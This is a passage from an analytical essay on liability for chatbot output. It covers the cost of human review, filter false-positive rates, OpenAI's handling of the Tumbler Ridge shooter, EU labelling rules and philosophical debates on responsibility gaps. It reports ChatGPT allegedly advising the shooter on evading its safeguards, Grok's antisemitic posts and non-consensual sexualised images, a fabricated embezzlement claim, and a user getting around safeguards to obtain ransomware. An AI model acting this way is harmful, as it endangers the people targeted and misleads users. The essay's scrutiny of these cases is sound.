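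Under the proposal, it would matter less who had read a particular chat. A court could ask whether the company had tested for a known danger and what it had done about the results. Early testing would also protect some people whom a later lawsuit could not help, including those with claims against a bankrupt company. Disney has offered to open the bidding at $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's technology, so the technology may outlast the company that was sued.

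But arguing over whether precautions were "reasonable" would be expensive. Goldman objected similarly to the use of industry standards in the Walters case, because the parties can dispute what the industry is, what its standards are and whether a company should have done better. Large providers can afford those disputes more easily than small ones. A duty limited to children would also not protect the adults in Grok's pictures or most victims of defamation.

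Florida's attorney general has proposed a tougher law against companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes, with heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. By contrast, the White House's framework for national legislation advises against letting states hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of a model, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*

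If Congress adopted that recommendation, the exemption could block many claims over shootings, malware and sexual fakes, in which a user broke the law. It would have less effect on a case like Starbuck's, because asking a chatbot an ordinary question about an activist is not unlawful. The wording would matter a great deal for a company that had made the unlawful use easy. A broad exemption would let the company blame the user however badly it had designed the product, while a narrower one could protect careful developers and still let a jury consider the design.

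## What human reviewers see and what they miss

Several of those lawsuits depend on what a company knew about its chatbot's output. The surest way for its staff to know what an answer contained is to read it, but they read very few answers.

### How many people it would take to read everything

By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, which summarises research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. Suppose a reviewer needs 30 seconds to read a message and its answer, and works for eight hours, or 28,800 seconds, a day:

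2.5 billion × 30 ÷ 28,800 ≈ 2.6 million people

If reviewers took weekends off, OpenAI would need about 3.6 million of them. The number of messages is probably higher now, because ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users then and was close to a billion in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). Thirty seconds is also optimistic for reviewing a long program, or a reply that makes sense only in the context of an hour of earlier conversation.

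Grok's public pictures would have been a much smaller job. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's figures imply about 4.62 million images in 11 days, or 420,000 a day. At ten seconds each:

420,000 × 10 ÷ 28,800 ≈ 146 people

At $20 an hour, a ten-second human review of each request would have cost less than six cents. xAI would have needed extra staff for the busiest days, and users would have waited longer for their pictures. A reviewer can't find out in ten seconds whether the woman in a photograph has consented, but can see that someone has asked Grok to undress her. That would have been enough to enforce a ban on all such edits, since the ban would have applied whether or not she had consented.

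OpenAI could not have people read every ChatGPT answer and still offer a similar service. But xAI could have had someone check every picture before Grok posted it, or limited the feature to the number its staff could check, so the volume of images is a poor excuse for not reviewing them.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Companies usually have software choose what their reviewers read. Let *q* be the share of messages that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless messages that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are right is then

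(q × r) ÷ (q × r + (1 − q) × f)

Suppose 1 message in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of 2.5 billion messages, 25,000 would be harmful. The filter would flag 24,750 of them, plus about 2.5 million harmless ones, so about 1 flag in 100 would be correct.

The table compares this filter with two less sensitive settings. It allows two minutes per flag because a reviewer has to read some of the surrounding conversation.

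| Filter setting | Harmful messages missed per day | Harmless messages flagged per day | Flags that are right | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 250 | 2.5 million | 1% | 10,500 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 2,500 | 250,000 | 8% | 1,100 |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.001% | 7,500 | 25,000 | 41% | 180 |

The last setting is by far the cheapest, but it misses 30 times as many harmful messages as the first.

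High accuracy can be almost meaningless when harm is this rare. The first filter would be right about 99.9% of messages, but a filter that never flagged anything would be right about 99.999%. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for its moderation systems, which is hard to interpret without knowing whether the figure covers all posts or only those TikTok removed.

Reviewers can correct many false alarms, as Fontana and colleagues' human reader did with the Grok conversations, but they can also dismiss correct flags. If they dismissed one in ten of the harmful messages that the first filter caught, they would let 2,475 through, about ten times as many as the filter had missed. That error rate is plausible, because people searching for something, such as weapons in luggage, tend to miss it more often when it is rare. Even a careful reviewer may be unable to tell an attacker's question about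 malware from a defender's.

### What companies do with flags, appeals and complaints

OpenAI says its internal experts review material in its work against child sexual abuse only when a classifier has flagged it. It uses set criteria to judge the risk in the most serious cases of possible violence, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones. It treats possible self-harm differently. According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not automatically refer such cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. If parents have linked their account to a teenager's, OpenAI may alert them, but it does not let them read the conversations.

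Anthropic uses versions of Claude as classifiers. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that several can monitor one conversation at the same time, each for a different kind of harm. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Anthropic would have needed about 260 human reviewers to spend two minutes on each. The total includes accounts that broke other rules, such as the limits on which countries may use Claude, so it doesn't show how many users were dangerous.

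Appeals give a rough idea of how many bans were mistakes. Banned users made 398,000 appeals in those six months, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. In the second half of 2024, it reversed about 4%, based on the figures in its *Platform Security* (2025).

The 42,000 reversals are only 0.4% of all the bans, but most banned users did not appeal. If the unappealed bans had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, there would have been about 1.2 million mistakes. The real number is probably well below that, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. But some users with a good case will have given up or opened another account.

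Complaints can catch what a filter misses only if someone at the company reads them. In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) created a ChatGPT account for an imaginary 13-year-old girl in Dublin and asked about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders. They reported the 20 most harmful answers through OpenAI's form for European users. OpenAI replied to one report within two weeks and did not identify which one, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. This was a small test with one account. OpenAI's staff may have read the other reports without replying, but a user who gets no reply can't tell whether anyone has read the complaint.

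### The costs to users and reviewers

OpenAI says it limits what reviewers can see, makes them work in secure systems and requires confidentiality. These rules reduce the risk of leaks, but a stranger still reads what the user may have thought was private.

A less sensitive filter protects users' privacy but makes the reviewers' work more distressing. At two minutes per flag, a reviewer reads 240 flagged messages a day. With the most sensitive filter in the table, two or three of these would be harmful and the rest would come from innocent people. The least sensitive filter would expose far fewer innocent people's messages to reviewers, but about 100 of each reviewer's 240 would be harmful.

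Reading or viewing such material all day can make people ill. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Chatbot companies handle some of the same material. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day.

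Hash matching can spare reviewers from looking at known abuse images again. It accounted for 12,614 of Anthropic's 15,079 reports to the same centre in that period. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new images, which are more likely to need a human check.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months before she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old shot her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

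In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025. Staff then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not tell the police because they did not find "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral.

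The Standard relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated the case. Some thought the conversations pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but they decided against it. One lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's investigators recommended a referral and that the company twice rejected the recommendation, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI denies the suit's claim that it was protecting its image or valuation, and says its chief executive, Sam Altman, was not involved.

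If the Journal's report is right, the filter found the right account and some reviewers recognised the danger, so hiring more reviewers would not have helped. The failure was in the rule for calling the police, or in how the leaders applied it.

OpenAI has since made the rule more flexible, because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a method or a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account to the police if it discovered the account today. This suggests that the old rule was too narrow, although O'Leary already knew about the attack when writing the letter. To judge the decision fairly, one would need to know how many accounts had looked equally alarming in 2025 but belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

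Reporting all those people would have done some harm. According to Seek Your Sounds, OpenAI says it avoids excessive enforcement partly because a police visit can be distressing. Geist (2026) argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that Canada should demand more openness from AI companies instead of more reports to the police. Openness would help outsiders judge the threshold for reporting, but it would not have warned the school.

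The ban did little to protect anyone else. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, and OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return did not detect it. The company found the account only after her name became public.

CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) relays reports by the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT advised the shooter on getting around its safeguards and praised an ammunition device she had made. OpenAI replied in a court filing that the model had declined more than 1,800 of her prompts and urged her to seek professional help more than 500 times. Both claims could be true. But if many of those refusals came from her second ChatGPT account, they were a strong reason for someone to review it.

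Survivors, victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI. In the Florida State University case, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned. But its staff had reviewed Van Rootselaar's first account, so these plaintiffs can argue that it knew of a danger and should have acted. The court has not decided whether that knowledge gave OpenAI a legal duty to warn anyone, and is due to hear the company's motion to dismiss on 11 February 2027. Altman has apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

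This gives companies an incentive not to review accounts. If nobody at OpenAI had looked at the account, the plaintiffs would have a weaker case, even though the company would have done less to prevent the attack. A court can reduce this incentive by also asking what a careful company would have reviewed.

The case also shows that private chats can become public. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the conversations, apart from guidance on weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and an American law that protects electronic communications, but Corley found the company had not shown that the American law applies to ChatGPT. She also noted that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. A living user might have a better argument for keeping the chats private.

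### When review can replace a label

European law gives publishers a reason to have people check AI-written text. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act has required deployers to label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

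Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) set a fairly high standard for this exemption. Reviewers must know the subject and examine the substance of the text, which includes checking the facts. It is not enough to correct the spelling, approve the text without really engaging with it, or have another AI system check it. If AI makes substantive changes after an editor has approved the text, the exemption no longer applies. The publisher should also make it easy to find the name and contact details of whoever is responsible.

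Under the exemption, a newspaper can leave out the label only if an editor reviews the article and someone accepts ultimate legal responsibility for it. The newspaper therefore cannot use the editor's approval to avoid the label and then blame the software for a false accusation.

The labelling rule does not cover most chatbot output, because it applies only to text available to a fairly large and open-ended group of readers. The Commission excludes, for example, a news summary that only the user who requested it can see. Grok's posts about politics on X probably count as published, and nobody reviews them first. But a label would do little to prevent harm, because readers of a chatbot's account already know that AI wrote the posts.

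The exemption for reviewed text does not cover deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. A deployer must disclose that these are artificial even if an editor has approved them, although the rules are lighter for obvious satire, fiction and art.

Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but regulators will find it hard to tell from a finished article whether anyone checked it. They could start with how many articles the publisher produces. If a website publishes 300 AI-written articles a day and names one editor, that person has 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day.

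## Whether responsibility is lost when nobody approves the output

In most cases so far, no employee had read the harmful output before it reached the user or the public. Some philosophers think that when a machine causes harm in this way, there may be nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias made this argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and much of the later debate responds to it.

### Matthias's argument

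Matthias started with ordinary objects. Someone who uses a candle properly is responsible if it burns their house down, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles are not supposed to explode. People learn from a machine's instructions, whether written or generally understood, how it will behave, and this gives them control over it.

Learning machines upset this arrangement, according to Matthias. The argument has three steps:

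1. It is fair to blame someone for what a machine does only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over it.
2. Nobody, including the maker and the operator, can predict or control every action of a machine that learns.
3. For some of those actions, it is therefore unfair to blame anyone.

Matthias gave two main reasons for the loss of control. A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers that people cannot interpret directly, so its makers can only test it and watch what it does. Some machines also keep learning by trial and error after they are sold, which makes mistakes unavoidable. One example is an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, causing the executive to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will fall overall, but could not have predicted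 that particular wait.

Matthias did not think human review would solve the problem. If an expert were available to check every decision, nobody would need the machine. Other machines work too fast for a person to supervise, or have information the supervisor lacks. He thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, and concluded that morality and the law would have to deal with the gap in responsibility somehow.

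### How well the argument fits chatbots

Matthias's point about prediction applies to a chatbot's individual answers. A provider cannot tell from a model's parameters what it will write, and the same question can get different answers. His point about learning during use applies to Tay, which picked up language from strangers, but not to Grok, whose parameters do not change as it answers people. Grok behaved differently in July 2025 largely because people at xAI had changed its instructions.

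Providers also have a lot of control over how often their models fail. Anthropic's usual system prompt, for example, cut Fable 5.1's harmful answers by about nine-tenths in the company's own test. A provider can often predict the number of failures too. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers a day, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being abusive:

Expected number of abusive answers: 10,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,000

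Standard deviation: √(10,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9999) ≈ 32

On about 95% of days, the number of abusive answers would be between 940 and 1,060, although nobody could predict which answers would be abusive. Real failures are less regular because a jailbreak prompt can spread quickly, but a provider can expect that too.

Matthias dismissed statistics of this kind because knowing that 97% of elevators work almost perfectly does not guarantee that a particular one will. That is true, but someone at the chatbot company has still decided to accept about a thousand abusive answers a day, and it may be fair to blame them for that decision. Matthias allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive elevators without a proper warning. He treated this as a separate question, but with chatbots it is usually the more important one.

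The first step of the argument is also too strict if it requires control over each action. *Find the Gap* points out that people routinely lack full knowledge and control when they deal with one another, and we still hold them responsible. For example, a newspaper's owner does not know what every reporter will write, but can be to blame for hiring a known liar.

### Blame for a foreseeable kind of failure

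*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that a driver with epilepsy can be responsible for injuring a cyclist during a seizure, despite having no control over the car at that moment. The driver did not know when a seizure would come, but chose to drive knowing that one could cause a crash. In the same way, a company can be responsible for a chatbot's output if it knew what kind of harm the chatbot might do.

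Knowing that an action might cause harm isn't always enough to make someone blameworthy. Every driver knows that driving might kill someone, but we don't usually blame careful drivers for accidents they could not have avoided. Blame also depends on how big the risk was and how easily the person could have reduced it. Both factors count against xAI in the case of Grok's sexualised images, because a few plain words were often enough to produce them and competing chatbots refused similar requests.

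Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle without trying to find and reduce its risks. Once it sets off, she can neither control it nor predict exactly what it will do, and it injures some bystanders. Königs thinks she is plainly to blame, because she was negligent. A responsibility gap can therefore exist only if nobody was careless or meant to cause harm.

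Königs leaves open the possibility of responsibility gaps, but challenges people who believe in them to say when they occur. They would have to describe conduct for which someone would be to blame if an ordinary machine did the damage, but not if an autonomous one did.

By this test, several of Grok's failures leave no gap in responsibility. xAI apparently did not try its July 2025 update on a few hostile threads, and X kept image editing open for days after warning users about illegal pictures. People made both choices, and it doesn't matter that none of them had seen the posts or pictures in advance.

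Critics also worry that responsibility gaps would encourage companies to be careless. Königs replies that a gap never excuses carelessness, so companies would still have a reason to avoid it. That is right in principle, but in practice outsiders have to be able to detect the carelessness, and most of the evidence is in the companies' own records.

### What remains of the gap

If we set aside careless companies and malicious users, two kinds of case remain. One is a failure that nobody could reasonably have expected. Grok 4's web searches for its own surname, which could turn up the old "MechaHitler" posts, may be an example. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* accepts that there may be a responsibility gap when the consequences are unforeseeable. But this excuse soon stops applying, because a company that has seen a failure once can expect it to happen again.

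The other kind of case is a familiar failure that a careful company has made rare but cannot eliminate. Suppose an employer asks a chatbot an innocent question about a job applicant, and it falsely answers that the applicant has a criminal record. The provider had tested the model well and corrected every error it knew about. If the applicant loses the job as a result, there may be nobody to blame.

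Philosophers disagree about whether to call this a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that the technology creates one. John Danaher summarises the reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*: there is no gap if we can trace the harm to a responsible person, and none if we can't, because the demand to hold someone responsible is then misplaced.

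The second half of this argument is hasty, because the applicant may be wrong to demand that someone be punished but right to want an explanation, a correction and compensation. In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne makes a related objection to Königs, who thinks that gaps might exist without being much of a problem. Champagne argues that the word "gap" already implies that something is wrong, so it makes no sense to speak of a gap that troubles nobody. Part of this dispute is about definitions, and *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes splitting it into two more precise ones.

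The applicant can still get help even if nobody is to blame. Königs separates blame from a moral duty to pay for damage, and suggests that it may be fair to make people pay even if they are not to blame. Product liability law already does this, though it often excludes damage to reputation. Matthias mentions taxes and insurance as ways for society to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

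### The problem of many hands

The responsible person can also be hard to identify when too many people were involved. Thompson (1980) described this problem in government, where many officials contribute to a decision in different ways. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the whole group. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each official contributed and whether they did so willingly, and then to examine their excuses one by one.

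*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise to show how shared blame differs from a responsibility gap. The ferry capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987, and nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was poorly designed. Several people were to blame, but it was hard to work out how much blame each deserved.

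Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in 1996, as one of four barriers to holding people accountable. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, updated the four barriers for machine learning. All four barriers appear in the chatbot cases.

| Barrier | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | So many people contribute that each can point to another | Several departments at Meta approved the rule allowing romantic talk with children |
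| "Bugs" | People treat errors as an unavoidable part of software | xAI blamed a code update for Grok's antisemitic posts |
| The computer as scapegoat | People blame the machine, which cannot bear moral blame | Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said |
| Ownership without liability | A company owns the software but disclaims responsibility for it | X's terms make users responsible for the AI content they create |

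Machine learning increases the number of people involved. Different groups may choose the data, train the model, test it and monitor it after release. Other companies then build products on the model, as the developers of Alien Chat did with a foreign one. Machine learning also makes the excuse about bugs more believable, because some errors are unavoidable in a system that works with probabilities. But Cooper and colleagues point out that people's idea of an unavoidable error changes. Once better tools exist, an error that used to count as bad luck may become a sign of negligence.

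Cooper and colleagues consider it difficult but possible to trace harm back through all these stages. The Grok case supports their view, since xAI's engineers found the harmful instructions within days. The company could presumably also have found out who approved the update, though it did not say so publicly. In such cases, the public may not know who is responsible even though the company does.

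Kiener (2025) argues that AI tends to produce too many responsible people rather than too few. Grok's sexualised images are a good example. Users asked for them, staff designed a feature that supplied them, and managers left it running. Each group did something different, so blaming one does not reduce the blame the others deserve.

### When a reviewer takes the blame

A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system.

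One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators had shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator for a crucial water level, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which were misleading because that tank stayed full. The plant's managers had also ignored problems with clogged filters.

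Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the automated system handed control to the pilots. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus planes, which pilots monitor more than they fly. They reacted wrongly, and the plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze. Airbus knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes.

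A person who reviews a chatbot's output can end up in a similar position. The company decides which filter selects the material, how long the reviewer has for each item, and when to call the police. A reviewer who reads 240 flags a day, nearly all of them false alarms, will probably eventually dismiss a dangerous one. The company can then say that a trained employee approved it. An editor who has 96 seconds for each AI-written article and has accepted editorial responsibility for all of them is even more exposed to blame.

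The main argument against treating human review as a solution is that a company can add a reviewer who has no real chance of catching the harm, which would mainly give everyone else someone to blame. Review could even make the system less safe if engineers relax other safeguards because they think a person is checking.

Blaming an employee can protect a company even without formal review. An xAI engineer blamed a new colleague for Grok's instructions about Musk and Trump. The colleague may well have written them, but the company's managers had apparently let individuals change what Grok told millions of people.

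Elish studied how the public, mainly in the United States, assigned blame after a few famous accidents, so her examples cannot show how often operators are blamed. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer rather than the technicians, who could only have known that the machine had malfunctioned when patients complained of pain. The accidents also came to light slowly, after months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault.

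A reviewer with enough information, time and authority can fairly be held responsible, and so is not a crumple zone. If xAI had hired people to check each photograph and request, and had let them stop Grok from undressing anyone, it would have been fair to expect them to catch the obvious cases. The OpenAI employees who wanted to report the future Tumbler Ridge attacker had enough information but not the authority to decide, so it would be unfair to blame them for the decision, however carefully the company had set up its review.

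### Credit for good output and blame for bad

Users are more directly involved in producing the output than anyone at the provider. Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, argue that people who use generative AI earn less credit for good output than blame for bad. One reason is that credit normally depends on skill and effort, while carelessness or a bad motive is enough for blame. Someone who gets a fine poem from a one-line request has done little to be proud of, but using an equally short request to get a humiliating picture of a colleague is seriously wrong.

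Ryuki Hayashi got ransomware code from AI tools. He deserves little admiration as a programmer for that code, but using the tools did not make his plan to extort money any less blameworthy.

The asymmetry is less convincing when the user acted in good faith. The journalist who asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit did not ask it to accuse Mark Walters of embezzlement. A journalist who published that accusation without checking it would deserve blame for carelessness, but less blame than someone who had invented it.

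Companies sometimes advertise what their models can do and take credit for good answers that none of their staff have read, but say that users are responsible for the bad ones. If a company's work on a model is enough for it to deserve credit for the good answers, it cannot avoid blame for the bad ones merely because none of its staff read them.

### The cases compared

The table gives the outcomes reported so far.

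| Case | Who asked for the output | What the company or developer had done | Human review | Who faced a sanction, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay's abusive posts | Trolls | Released a chatbot that learned from strangers | None before posting | Nobody; Microsoft apologised |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Trolls and other users | Added new instructions and restored old ones | None before posting | Turkey blocked some access to Grok; no fine or conviction |
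| Grok's sexualised images | Users, often about strangers | Let users edit other people's photographs | None before posting | No final penalty for X or xAI; investigations and lawsuits continue |
| Alien Chat | Paying users | Wrote prompts that allowed explicit sexual content | Only of the characters' descriptions | Two developers went to prison for producing and disseminating obscene material for profit |
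| Hayashi's ransomware | Hayashi | Offered models whose safeguards he got around | None reported | Hayashi got a suspended prison sentence for creating a virus |
| Air Canada's refund advice | A customer | Put an inaccurate chatbot on its website | None reported | The airline had to pay for failing to take reasonable care |
| ChatGPT's claim about Walters | A journalist | Offered a model that sometimes made things up, with warnings | None reported | Nobody; OpenAI won in court |
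| Character.AI and Sewell Setzer | A 14-year-old user | Made characters that claimed to be human | None reported | Nobody; the companies settled |
| ChatGPT and the Tumbler Ridge attacker | The attacker | Set a narrow rule for calling the police | Yes, after an automatic flag | No court ruling; OpenAI had banned the account |

None of these courts excused a company merely because nobody had read the output. Air Canada had to pay although no employee was reported to have seen the advice, and the trial court in Shanghai held the lack of checks against Alien Chat's developers. OpenAI won the Walters case, but partly because there was no proof of negligence. These decisions are too few to show how other courts will rule.

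The people sentenced to prison worked alone or in small groups and left clear evidence of what they wanted. Hayashi admitted his motive, and the developers of Alien Chat and of the image service in Yuyao wrote theirs into their prompts. Large companies have so far faced orders, damages and settlements instead. The problem of many hands probably explains part of the difference. The small developers also set out to provide forbidden material, whereas the large companies mostly tolerated a risk of it, which is often less serious.

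The size of the sanction has had little to do with the amount of harm. Air Canada had to compensate one customer over a fare, while X and xAI have yet to face a final penalty for pictures that harmed far more people. Gaps in the law and slow investigations explain much of that delay, so it does not mean that nobody was to blame for the pictures.

The Walters case comes closest to the responsibility gap that Matthias described, because the journalist had asked an ordinary question and the court found no proof that OpenAI had been careless. But Walters had no damages to recover, so there was little harm for anyone to answer for.

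The Tumbler Ridge case is different because people at OpenAI did read the conversations. Not calling the police was a human decision, so Matthias's argument about unpredictable machines would not remove any blame for it.

The table probably overstates how often someone is held responsible for a chatbot's output. A case normally begins when somebody notices that a chatbot contributed to the harm, and victims of malware rarely notice this.
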